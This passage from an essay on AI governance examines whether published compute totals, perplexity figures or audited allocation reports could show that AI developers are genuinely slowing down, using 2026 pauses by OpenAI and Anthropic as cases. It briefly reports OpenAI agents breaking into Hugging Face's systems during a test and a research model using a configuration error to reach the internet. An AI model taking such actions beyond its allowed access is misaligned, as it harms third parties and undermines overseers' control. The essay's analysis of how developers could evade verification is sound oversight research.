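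The calculation also assumes that the outside estimate exactly matches the true value. Half of all estimates will be lower than the true value, and at 8 months any of those would still be compatible with the false claim. For a 95% chance of contradicting the claim, the gap has to be the square of the error factor, which doubles the waiting times in the table. A false claim of flat compute could then go uncontradicted for about 16 months, even with the best grade of estimate.

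Outsiders do have better estimates of how many chips a developer uses in total. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI is about 1.4 times the low end of its 90% range. If a company's fleet normally quadruples every year, a company that stopped expanding would fall that far below its expected size in about three months. But Epoch AI published its estimates for the end of 2025 more than eight months after that date. Fleet size is also only indirect evidence of how much a developer trains.

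A rival that correctly saw a developer's training compute fall below trend would still have to work out why. The developer might have run short of money or chips, or switched to methods that need less compute.

### Whether less compute means slower progress

According to published estimates, better methods let developers get roughly 3 to 6 times as much from the same compute each year. If compute also grows fivefold each year, the combined gain is 15- to 30-fold. A developer that holds its compute flat still gets the 3- to 6-fold gain from better methods. On a logarithmic scale, that is 41 to 53% of its former rate of progress, so stopping all growth in compute would slow its progress by roughly half.

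The slowdown could be smaller if the developer used the spare compute for experiments to find better methods, or larger if it also limited its experiments.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns of a "software overhang". If a developer delays its training runs but keeps improving its methods, the improvements pile up unused. Other developers could steal or copy them in the meantime, and progress could come suddenly when training resumes. A low published total could therefore be accurate and reflect a real delay while the developer was preparing for a larger jump.

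OpenAI has proposed measuring progress more directly. In late 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's log-perplexity figures, which measure how badly a model predicts a fixed sample of text, in this case OpenAI's own code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on this or another measure, and to cross it only after meeting a safety requirement.

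thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers perplexity much better than compute alone because so much of the recent speed-up seems to come from efficiency. But OpenAI's figures cover only pre-training. As thezvi points out, they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models released almost three years apart. Anyone who had relied on them would have concluded that OpenAI had nearly stopped improving its models, when it had mostly moved its effort to reasoning and post-training. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because they divide text into tokens differently.

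Compute is measured in the same unit everywhere. A large enough cut in compute for both training and experiments would almost certainly slow a developer down, but outsiders could not work out the size of the slowdown from a published total.

### Whether rivals would learn it in time

A total published with a finished model comes too late for many of the decisions it is meant to influence. The developer chose the size of the run months earlier, and its rivals have since started their own runs. Because leads last only a few months, a rival that waited for proof before slowing down might wait longer than that.

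Rivals could instead treat each total as evidence about the next one. They would have some reason to trust a developer that had announced modest runs for several years and then published totals that matched. This approach is reasonable for slow changes, but it doesn't help with pauses of a few weeks.

Developers have often disclosed their restraint late. According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If the account is accurate, that was a real sacrifice, but a rival reading about it in October could no longer respond by holding back its own model over the same months.

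### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had since stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also reported that OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while continuing smaller-scale training.

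OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that it had restarted the large run for future versions of GPT-6 Astra on 28 August, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Neither post gives a compute total, the size of the delayed run, or the number of chips that stood idle.

Two days later OpenAI released Astra, which it said came from its largest training run yet. If OpenAI had published an accurate compute total for Astra, it would have been a company record, and nobody could have told from it that the company had paused anything.

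A total records how much computing a developer did, but not when, so a pause may not show up in it. Suppose OpenAI planned a 100-day run of 1e27 FLOP and paused it for 14 days. If the run finished 14 days late, the total would still be 1e27. If OpenAI kept the original end date, the total would be 8.6e26, a 14% drop that is well within the margin of error of even the best outside estimate.

A comparison with the industry trend wouldn't help either. At fivefold growth a year, the trend rises about 6% in two weeks, which is far less than the differences between one model and the next.

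OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI published the date in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October. A rival that slowed down in response and waited for that announcement would have lost another 22 days.

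The pause had little independent confirmation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release. This confirms that OpenAI told the government about a plan, but not that any training stopped. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September name no outside party that checked the pause.

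METR and another safety research group, Redwood Research, had examined some of OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year and found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), neither group had verified the fixes. Outsiders with some access to a company may therefore be unable to confirm its claims unless they are asked to check those specific claims.

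The cost of the pauses is also uncertain. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the compute used to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025, or $22 million a day. The lost training time probably cost much more than the investigation, but how much more depends on whether OpenAI used the idle chips for other work.

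OpenAI may well have done what it said. It had an embarrassing security failure to fix, which gave it a reason to pause regardless of what its rivals did. That reason makes its account more plausible than a published compute total could.

### Anthropic's delayed run

Anthropic's delay is a harder case because the company says no incident prompted it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November by the company's chief executive, sets out principles for AI legislation and the steps Anthropic has taken towards them. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment.

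On the fivefold trend, training compute would rise about 20% in six weeks, which is still too little for outsiders to detect. The finished model could also use as much compute as Anthropic originally planned, or more. The blog techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside the company had seen the November start date, so there was no public plan to compare with the new one. It also notes that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, so customers saw no delay.

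Some of Anthropic's other steps wouldn't appear in a compute total. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and planned to add more than 100. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Both steps could slow its progress without reducing the size of any training run.

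### Proposals to publish compute

Since September 2026, several people have proposed ways to make such claims easier to check. In the first part of his essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that these evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI agreed to follow Anthropic in admitting them. Evaluators could see whether a training run had stopped, and the company would not have to publish the run's size.

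In a proposal from 10 November, Lifland calls for companies to report regularly how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and for third-party auditors to check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the computing they could see matched the report, and that the company wasn't using other chips they couldn't see. Lifland argues that nearly every rule for slowing AI development needs both checks, because a company could otherwise use hidden chips to break the rule.

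In a scheme Dean and Larsen describe, a company would log the user, chip type, time and purpose of every job on its chips. It would then sort the jobs into categories and publish each category's share every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. Each report would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as not improving capabilities. They recommend starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving to financial disclosures or another channel with "real liability".

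In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on research that makes models more capable, and cuts this to 19% when it slows down. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if the company tried to deceive them, so a cut that large would be easy to see. But they say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, and the 6% depends on extra measures that nobody has tried at a frontier company.

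In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% reduces this research compute to slightly under a quarter of its previous level. If the company's fleet quadruples every year, it returns to that level after about 13 months. A fixed percentage would therefore slow growth only temporarily unless the company stopped adding chips or lowered the cap.

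Neither Amodei's plan nor Pachocki's centres on compute. Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers, instead of a compute cap, to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Pachocki chose perplexity as his measure, and OpenAI published its perplexity figures even though they gave competitors a clearer idea of its progress. That disclosure weakens the argument that a rounded compute total is too sensitive to release.

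### Which disclosure would help most

The table compares four things a developer could publish to support a restraint claim.

| Disclosure | When rivals learn it | What outsiders could check | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bound announced in advance | Before the run | Little, unless the developer has too few chips to exceed it | Split the work into several runs, or move it into experiments |
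| Parameters, tokens and chip-hours, with open weights | At release | The parameter count, and whether the figures agree | Train larger models and keep them private |
| R&D compute by quarter | Soon after each quarter | The amount against company accounts, and its use if auditors have access | Label capability research as safety work |
| A total after release | Months after the decision | Usually only its rough size | Leave out experiments and unreleased models |

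Publishing quarterly R&D compute would do the most to make restraint believable, provided that the developer gave an amount as well as a percentage and that auditors checked both. The figure covers the experiments that a model's total omits, and a public company could include it in the financial reports it already has to publish. It would still not reveal a two-week pause if the developer caught up before the quarter ended. Reports every two weeks would be more likely to show such a pause, but would also reveal more about the company's plans.

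An announced bound is the next most useful, because rivals can act on it before the run begins. If a developer promises that no run before July will exceed 1e27 FLOP, a single leaked document could show that it broke the promise, which would be much harder to show for a vague promise to "slow down". The bound would have to cover all the training behind a model, including that of any base model, or the developer could evade it by splitting one large run into two smaller ones.

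Companies might hesitate to set such bounds together. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat an agreement among AI companies to slow down as competitors restricting output, which US antitrust law may forbid. A company that announced its own limit without consulting the others would probably face less antitrust risk, but it couldn't be sure they would follow.

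Publishing the details with open weights gives outsiders the most to check, but it is an odd way to show restraint because rivals could build on the model while its developer slowed down.

A total published after release is the weakest of the four as evidence of restraint, though it would still be useful for research and for building a record over several years. It would be better if the developer also announced a limit beforehand, because rivals could then see whether it claimed to have stayed within that limit.

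The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, says outsiders can already verify the amount and allocation of a developer's compute, or will soon be able to, through audits, hard-to-falsify records, and features built into hardware. All of these require cooperation from the developer or its suppliers. On-site inspectors could see what the chips were running, which no published figure can prove. A hidden data centre would be missing from the developer's published figures, and auditors who didn't know about it couldn't correct them.
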